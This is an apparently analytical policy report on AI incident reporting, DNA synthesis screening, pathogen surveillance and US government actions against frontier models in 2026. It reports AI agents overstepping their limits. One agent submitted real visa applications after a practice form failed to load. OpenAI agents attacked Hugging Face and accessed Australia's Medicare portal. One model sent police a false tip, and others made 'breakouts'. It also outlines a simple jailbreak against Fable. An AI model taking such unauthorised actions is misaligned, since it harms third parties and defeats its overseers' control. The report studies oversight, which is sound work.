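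A developer needs good evidence to explain an agent's behaviour, so the agencies advise keeping the model's weights, its saved versions, the test environment and tamper-resistant logs, including records of actions that the safeguards rejected. Investigators can't always recreate an incident because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this problem and asked for common reporting formats.

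The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that kept no logs might then have trouble defending itself in court.

### The White House's reporting process

A week before the practices came out, the White House had demanded stronger reporting. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traced the demand to incidents, reported by Anthropic, that involved government systems. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

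The Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the government had not said how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused.

At a meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would therefore cover both misuse and control incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but its head, Jay Clayton, soon indicated that it was considering mandatory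 reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Officials met developers again in early December, and the published commitments concerned oversight inside the companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies would hire outside auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. As far as the public record shows, developers still had no federal reporting form, deadline or penalty.

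The auditors could be as useful as the reporting process. Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, said in October that the government would not just wait for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance.

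### How quickly the notices arrived

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show where the delays occur.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public disclosure on 21 July |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | Australian government told on 10 September |
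| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Police told in early October |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the company discovered this on 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day.

The formal channels added little. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. GovAI says these voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important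 questions open.

The Medicare case went worse. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the Australian government had an obvious interest in hearing about the access at once. OpenAI knew by the end of August at the latest, so it took at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the government. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a notice by 3 September at the latest, but the law was not yet in force, and the report would have gone to New York. None of the three laws in the first table requires a developer to tell a government outside the law's territory that an agent has entered that government's system. The October practices advise telling affected parties, but they came out five weeks too late for this case.

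In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what its model had done. The police criticised a gap of about two months, but the company told them within roughly a fortnight of detecting the tip. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made almost no difference, and it might even reward developers for not looking hard for incidents. Reporting laws therefore need to be combined with a duty to monitor agents, or with audits that look for incidents the company missed.

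After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA. In mid-September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). On 25 September, it disclosed that its models may also have targeted US government websites, and former officials had warned of such intrusions in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

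### The costs of compulsory reporting

The case for legally requiring AI companies to report to the government is fairly strong, since voluntary reports have often come late and companies can leave out whatever embarrasses them. But a badly designed requirement could reduce the amount of useful information the government gets, even if it receives more reports.

Governments could receive more reports than they can read. In late September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) put the number of cases under investigation in the tens of thousands. The 2024 proposal for capability reports budgeted for at most 1,000 a year. These figures count different things, and many of the incidents may be trivial, but an office set up to read 1,000 reports a year could not read tens of thousands. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions make this worse,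 because companies will report anything doubtful to avoid liability. They cite problems at the CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of online child sexual abuse material, as an example.

Sorting reports by severity would help, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo suggests adapting the system CISA uses to prioritize software flaws. A developer could report a break-in at a hospital immediately but send a monthly summary of failed escape attempts. The summary would show patterns without anyone having to read each case on the day it happened.

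The legal risk to companies is harder to fix. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to win a case. In October the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, whose duties include organising criminal and civil enforcement. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, which is designing the reporting process. A company's lawyers could reasonably worry that anything it tells the Super Intelligence Force will reach the Justice Department's task force.

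AI companies might respond to a reporting deadline by filing on time but saying as little as possible. Engineers often have a good guess about the cause of a failure long before they can prove it, but a lawyer would probably cut that guess from the report. The government would then learn the date of the incident and the damage it did, but not the suspected cause, which would help prevent the next incident.

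Secrecy protects victims and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also makes warnings hard to use. In the first week of December, the NSA warned that the cryptography discoveries posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both statements could be true, because a serious weakness can still take time to exploit. But outsiders lacked the details to reconcile them, and the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

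### Making it safer to report

The usual remedy for legal exposure is protected disclosure, which limits how authorities can use what a company reports. GovAI recommends trying such safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The Federation of American Scientists' memo also proposes exempting reports from public-records requests and adapting whistleblower protections so that employees can speak up if their company does not.

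One precedent for this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust claims and some regulatory liability when they exchange information about digital threats. But in November CNA reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026, just as the White House was asking companies to share more.

At its meeting on 12 November, the White House task force encouraged agencies to relax their enforcement after cyber incidents. Accounts differ on which companies this would help. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, described a 12-month limit on liability meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies whose defences AI had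 overwhelmed.

A hospital that had reasonable security and was still breached by an AI-driven attack has little to be punished for, and relief from liability would encourage it to report the attack. But if a developer could escape liability by reporting that its own agent broke into the hospital, it would have less reason to contain its agents. A narrower protection could stop regulators from using the report itself against the developer while still letting them build a case from other evidence.

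How candid companies are also depends on who receives their reports. The memo noted in 2024 that companies might worry less about reporting to CAISI's predecessor, because its parent body is not a regulator. Michael's department doesn't regulate AI companies either, but it is a large potential customer, and a developer bidding for a contract might hesitate to tell it about a failure.

GovAI also recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered most of the incidents of 2026. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent back to its operator, which might have reduced the number of days between Hugging Face learning of the attack and OpenAI learning that it was responsible. Serious cases would get an independent investigation. The developer would then have to plan repairs,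 and someone would check that it had made them and share the lessons with its competitors.

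## Detecting biological threats outside the AI companies

AI developers can't see what people do with downloaded models and design tools, or what their customers do in a laboratory. Other people might notice, though, because anyone making a biological agent needs materials, and a successful attack leaves traces in clinics and often in sewers.

| Possible sign | Who sees it first | Where a warning normally goes |
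|---|---|---|
| An order for DNA or RNA | The supplier and its screening service | The FBI or another federal authority |
| A suspicious shipment | Border agents or carriers | A laboratory, though agents have no standard procedure for identifying the material |
| An unusual patient | A doctor or hospital laboratory | The local or state health department, then the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
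| A pathogen in wastewater | The laboratory that tests the sample | Health departments and the CDC |
| An unfamiliar genetic sequence | The laboratory that reads it | Health departments, if someone recognises its importance |

Most of the people who look for biological threats outside the AI companies have no regular contact with AI developers or with CAISI. Checks on orders and shipments can stop an attack before anyone is hurt, while disease surveillance can only limit the damage.

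### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Scientists often buy DNA by sending its sequence, a string of letters, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how a supplier screens these orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", staff investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA.

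The comparison is difficult because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, under the 2024 federal framework suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Software looked for each stretch's "best match", the known sequence it most resembled. A stretch was of concern if its best match came from an organism or toxin on a government control list, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence.

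A computer screening a DNA order can quickly find the best match, but it may overlook a dangerous organism that ranks second. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had a person assess the full list of matches. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while screening costs stayed roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee had to review every near match. A supplier that skips screening can therefore charge less, and Gammack warns that it may also win the orders a careful competitor delays or refuses.

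Checking the customer matters because the same sequence can be routine in an order from a vaccine laboratory and alarming in one from an unknown buyer. But the founder of a new biotech company may also be unknown to the seller, so strict checks can delay legitimate work.

### Why AI and new machines strain screening

Matching works when a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database, so it can miss AI-altered toxins like those in Microsoft's 2025 study. The Department of Health and Human Services' *SynNA Guidance 2023* had already recommended that screening expand to cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and include ways to detect sequences designed to evade matching.

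Judging a sequence by its function is much harder than looking for a resemblance, because biologists don't know what many sequences do. The 2024 framework was due to switch from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

If someone splits an order for a design among several suppliers, each supplier sees only its own part. Suppliers could compare orders, but they would be sharing customers' confidential research. An outside screening service that works for many suppliers could look for connections between orders without showing one company's orders to another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American industry of third-party screeners, although for broader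 reasons than detecting split orders.

Benchtop synthesizers let customers print DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a supplier. The company selling a machine can check who buys it but won't see what the buyer later makes, so any check on the sequence has to be built into the machine.

### The US rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it came 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

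The US policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including organisations that get it through another grantee. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Agriculture Department, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

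*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal screening guidance back to 2010, when it was voluntary. The 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal funding, but Executive Order 14292 told agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under that framework. The main change in 2026 is that NIST will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their screening. It will also set the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences.

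The policy also goes further on benchtop synthesizers. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. According to NTI, screeners will report flags directly, while suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. This should make it harder for a supplier to quietly ignore a suspicious order. But NIST still has to standardise the deadlines and procedures, and the FBI will need enough biologists to tell a dangerous order from a false match.

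The penalties fall mostly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university therefore has a strong reason to watch what its laboratories buy, but a private company that takes no federal research money faces no similar penalty.

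The largest gap is that the policy doesn't require suppliers to screen private customers. Suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little financial reason to start screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers other problems that biosecurity experts raised in interviews with *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about short pieces and divided orders. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but leaves many existing ones in use. It encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins. She also noted that scientists can alter an organism's DNA without making a sequence from scratch.

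NIST may also struggle to do its part. Stanford's Drew Endy said it has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Esvelt expects university biosafety officers to have much more work. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) had raised similar concerns about the shift from controlling organisms to controlling sequences. Officers who are used to inspecting stored pathogens may have little experience assessing genetic sequences.

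#### Extending the rules to private buyers

Congress could close the funding gap. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. It would cover resellers and machine makers as well as suppliers, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

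The idea has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Major suppliers also want a law. Both groups would benefit from one, because large suppliers already pay for screening that some competitors avoid, and AI companies would gain a safeguard that someone else operates. Their interests don't weaken the case for a law, but Congress should be careful about letting established suppliers write rules that keep smaller ones out.

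A national law would still not bind a foreign company with no American customers. Hopkins thinks the American market is large enough that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep selling there, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily find a weak supplier. That secrecy is hard to reconcile with a public list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need in order to follow the rules.

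### Shipments and border inspection

Border agents may be the next people to see dangerous material, but many of their past discoveries have depended on luck. Homeland Security News Wire reports that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. Legitimate institutions are also part of the problem. The Defense Department unknowingly shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and abroad, and some legitimate researchers deliberately bypass transport rules to avoid delays.

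A vial of laboratory-made genetic material can look like any other research sample. Without a standard protocol, customs agents who seize one may not know which laboratory should test it, how to store it, or how long they can reasonably hold it. Agents who treat the package as a routine customs matter may never consider these questions. Inspecting every research sample would be a poor solution, because many spoil in storage and nearly all are harmless.

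Faster identification of pathogens would help border agents. The startup Radical Numerics says its AI model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Before agents could rely on it, an independent test would have to show how often it misses pathogens or flags harmless samples. Even a perfect device at the border would miss DNA made inside the country from a sequence sent by email.

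### From the first patient to a warning

If nobody stops an attack, the next sign may be a patient with an ordinary-looking fever. A doctor usually tests for common causes first. If those tests are negative, the doctor may send a sample to a specialist laboratory, but many patients recover or die without anyone identifying the cause. A laboratory that finds a legally reportable disease tells the local or state health department, which informs the CDC. A single unusual case may not seem significant until someone connects it with similar cases at other hospitals.

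Each step takes time, and a contagious disease keeps spreading during the delay. Early in an outbreak, when cases grow at a steady rate:

cases after the delay = cases at the start × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose 50 people are infected and cases double every 5 days. If officials learn about the outbreak 20 days later, cases will have doubled four times, to 800. If they learn about it after 10 days, there will be only 200, a quarter as many.

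The formula doesn't fit an agent such as anthrax, which rarely spreads between people. An anthrax attack could infect most of its victims at once. Fast detection would still matter, because antibiotics work best before people become seriously ill.

#### Looking for pathogens in sewage

Wastewater testing can reveal an outbreak before patients see a doctor. Many pathogens leave genetic material in the stool of infected people, including some who don't feel ill. A laboratory can therefore test one sample from a treatment plant to look for infections among thousands of people. Laboratories usually use PCR, which copies a chosen genetic sequence until there is enough to detect.

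Testing sewage is cheap compared with testing people individually. However, PCR detects only the sequences a laboratory chooses to look for, so it might miss a new or heavily altered pathogen. Testing at treatment plants also misses homes with septic tanks and works poorly for diseases that leave little trace in sewage. A positive result shows only roughly where infected people are, so doctors still have to find and test them.

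Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting particular organisms, so it could reveal a pathogen that nobody had thought to test for. Software can look for sequences that resemble known viruses, contain suspicious combinations of genes, or become more common every week. Tracking which sequences are becoming more common could be especially useful against an AI-designed agent, because a sequence that spreads quickly is worrying even if no database contains anything like it.

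Pathogens are hard to detect in sewage because nearly all the genetic material there comes from harmless sources. If one fragment in every 100 million came from the pathogen, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find about ten, perhaps enough to notice. If cases were doubling every 5 days, the outbreak would have been one-sixteenth the size 20 days earlier. At that point, the laboratory would have expected to find fewer than one fragment in a billion, and would have needed to read 16 billion to find ten.

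If cases double every 5 days and the pathogen's share of the sample rises in proportion, each 5 days of earlier warning requires twice as much sequencing. The cost may not quite double, since large sequencing runs are often cheaper per fragment. A programme that promises to detect "any pathogen" early has to specify how early, and how much of the pathogen infected people must shed. Its performance in one city may also be a poor guide to its performance in another where rainwater or factory wastewater dilutes the sewage.

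### Monitoring before anyone knows what to look for

COVID-19 showed the weakness of waiting for a known threat. In February 2020, the CDC sent out test kits with a faulty component, and its rules largely limited testing to people who had been to China or had contact with a known case. The virus was already spreading locally, but doctors generally couldn't test the patients whose results would have shown it. Because so few people were tested, the count of confirmed cases made the outbreak look smaller than it was.

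Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the pandemic tested America's biological monitoring systems and that the systems failed. Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, developed their work on detection. They call for monitoring systems built for "continuous readiness", and their design covers which infrastructure to build and how to connect, fund and govern it.

When a detection system runs continuously rather than only in emergencies, staff learn what normal results look like in each place and season, so they can recognise unusual ones. Laboratories also keep their equipment, contracts and trained people. But taxpayers have to fund the system through years without an emergency, and legislators tend to cut programmes whose main achievement is preparedness.

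False alarms would make such a system harder to justify. Suppose 500 sites each test one sample a week, and one test in 1,000 wrongly reports a dangerous pathogen. The system would produce 26 false alarms a year. If deliberate attacks are very rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and health officials may start to ignore them.

Requiring a second positive test would reduce false alarms to about one every 38 years if the two tests' errors were independent. They often wouldn't be, because the same contamination or harmless relative of a pathogen could cause both results. And if the second test took 5 days, the outbreak in the earlier example would double while officials waited. Meanwhile, they could take steps that do little harm if the alarm is wrong, such as asking nearby hospitals to test certain patients, and save school closures or mass treatment for a confirmed result.

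The privacy risk depends on where the sample comes from. Sewage from a whole city reveals little about any one person, but sewage from a small building might show that someone there has a stigmatised disease. Metagenomic sequencing can also pick up human DNA. A monitoring programme could discard the human sequences, avoid sampling very small groups and bar police from using the data for unrelated investigations. Patient records need stricter protection because they contain names, though investigators need some of those names to trace an outbreak.

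The possible benefit of early detection is large enough to justify considerable spending. RAND's biosecurity strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Early detection would also help with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so its value doesn't depend on how likely an AI-enabled attack is.

### Working out who was responsible

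Health officials can start treating people before anyone knows where a pathogen came from, but the president would need much better evidence before punishing a country for releasing it. Investigators use genetic, forensic and intelligence evidence, and usually need more than one kind.

Investigators get genetic evidence by comparing the pathogen with known strains. A close match can point to a region or a laboratory's collection, and signs of engineering may suggest which methods someone used. Forensic evidence includes packaging, equipment and purchase records. Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or learned of a secret weapons programme. Investigators can use each kind of evidence to correct conclusions drawn from the others. For example, genetic evidence may trace a strain to a particular laboratory without showing whether the laboratory released it or a thief took it.

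The anthrax letters of 2001 show how slow it can be to trace a biological attack. Genetic analysis helped the FBI link the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory, but several people had access to the flask. Investigators used laboratory records and other evidence to identify a suspect, who died in 2008 before facing trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

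The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said in *Seeking the Source* (2026) that attribution had improved since the anthrax letters, but it still doubts that the United States is ready to attribute an attack. It warned that AI could help someone design an agent that existing methods can't trace, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A sequence with no close natural relative gives investigators less to compare it with. The commission thinks AI can also help attribution keep pace. However, a model's prediction of who designed a pathogen would be weak grounds for military action without supporting evidence.

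Even when the new screening rules fail to stop an attack, they could help investigators. Suppliers' records will be kept for at least eight years, so investigators could search them for orders that match parts of a pathogen. This is one reason the open letter to Congress asked for record-keeping as well as screening. The records would be less useful if the attacker had bought from a company outside the system.

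### Connecting biological clues with AI misuse

An AI company and a DNA supplier may each have evidence about a customer that is too weak to act on alone but could be much stronger when combined. Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and a certain kind of chatbot conversation is 1,000 times as common among dangerous customers as among others. After such a conversation, the chance that the customer is dangerous is still only about one in 1,000. If the same person also placed a DNA order that was equally strong evidence, the chance would rise to about one in two.

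That calculation assumes the clues are independent, which they often aren't. Virologists ask chatbots about viruses and also order viral DNA, so an innocent virologist could easily trigger both clues. Investigators would need to know the person's job and institution before the combination meant much. Still, they can combine the clues only if someone receives both.

The FBI is the most obvious candidate to compare serious reports from DNA suppliers and AI companies, because flagged DNA orders will go there and AI companies can already report suspected crimes to it. It could do this without giving AI companies a list of DNA customers or giving suppliers access to private conversations. After a seriously suspicious order, it could ask a developer to preserve the relevant logs while it sought legal authority to read them. But NTI's account of the new rules describes no such link with AI developers.

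Another possible link is a group that the White House science office agreed to convene under a research policy published in July 2026. According to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), the group's task is to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers. The group might notice that a new design tool makes current screening less reliable, but it would be less suited to handling an urgent report about a particular customer.

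NIST could make a simpler link between two of its own teams, CAISI and the staff who verify DNA screeners. If CAISI found a model that was good at redesigning dangerous proteins, NIST could check whether approved screeners still caught the redesigned versions and require fixes before the model's release. The two teams would need secure facilities for this work, and NIST would need money, which its new screening duties do not guarantee.

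## Who decides, and with what legal powers

Even if one office held all the evidence about a dangerous model or customer, someone would still have to decide what to do. A warning leads to action when there is an assessment, an official responsible for responding to it, a legal power that the official can use, a stated action, and a condition for ending that action. Governments can arrange most of this before a crisis, but the United States had arranged very little of it when it restricted two companies' most advanced models in June 2026.

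### Triggers agreed in advance

With a trigger, officials make much of the decision in advance. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when he worked in the White House and the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. If the virus had started spreading between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately.

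Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained human-to-human transmission. They worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unexpected rise, so Panjabi advised against briefing the president. Agreeing on the sign beforehand would also have made a real pandemic harder to dismiss.

Panjabi argues that nobody has set triggers in advance for responding to biological threats involving AI. Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts, but nobody had decided in advance what else should happen after such a discovery. Panjabi proposes three triggers.

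| What someone observes | What Panjabi says it requires |
|---|---|
| A person without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators red-team models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
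| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesizers |

These are sensible things to watch for, but they are less complete than the 2023 trigger because they leave out which official must act and how much evidence is enough. The novice laboratory trial was inconclusive, so an official who waits for proof may wait a long time. The responses are also slow. A watermarking system can't mark a sequence that someone has already designed, so a government would want these measures in place before the trigger is met. It would then need faster actions, such as asking suppliers to hold similar orders.

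How much evidence an official needs depends on what the action costs. Leaving side effects aside, an action is worth taking when:

chance that the threat is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent if the threat is real

Suppose an attack would cause $50 billion of damage. If suspending a model would prevent the attack and cost $1 billion, it would be worth doing when the chance of an attack was above 2%. If checking certain DNA orders more closely would also prevent it and cost $5 million, that would be worth doing when the chance was above 0.01%. Officials can therefore set a much lower threshold for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

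In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. Companies resist fixed triggers because vagueness gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Such a registry would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic's newest models were already on the market before the company learned what the government considered intolerable.

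### The order to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable is for the public, while Mythos is for selected users and has some of Fable's safeguards removed. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

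Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, and called the order unprecedented. Until then, the department had mostly used its export powers on AI hardware, such as advanced chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said developers might now need ways to check their users' nationality.

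The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

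The warning may have come from other companies. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cited earlier reports that Amazon and others had told the Commerce Department the models were vulnerable. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's strongest point is that suspending Fable would prevent little harm if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The harm prevented in the formula above would then be close to zero, so the suspension would fail the test even if the jailbreak was certainly real. But the government could reply that a narrow jailbreak was a sign that more serious ones would follow. Fable's underlying model was very capable, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A short suspension is also easier to reverse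 than an attack. Outsiders can't settle the argument without knowing what officials had seen, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

#### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said it could restore Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and about 100 reportedly got it back. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The public had been without Fable for 19 days.

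The terms became clearer when the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the company would also notify the government of malicious activity, and that the department kept the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* listed new classifiers to block harmful hacking requests, wider pre-release access for government testers, and information sharing on jailbreaks and misuse.

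While Anthropic refined the new classifiers, it sent some users' routine coding requests to an older model. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. If officials adopted such a scale, they could set a response for each level and avoid repeating the argument over Fable.

#### CAISI's part in the decision

The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

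CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the order. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's previous director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the post.

This account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and CAISI's findings are not public. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable, so CAISI may have had more say over the terms of the model's return than over its removal. However, Transformer also found that the safety documents for Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

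### The delay of GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos to some users, OpenAI announced that it would delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and first offer the model to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch.

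The request reportedly followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that officials worried about cyberattacks on infrastructure and misuse by hostile forces, and hoped a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats first. These reasons would apply to almost any strong model, and the public accounts don't mention a particular test result that led to the request.

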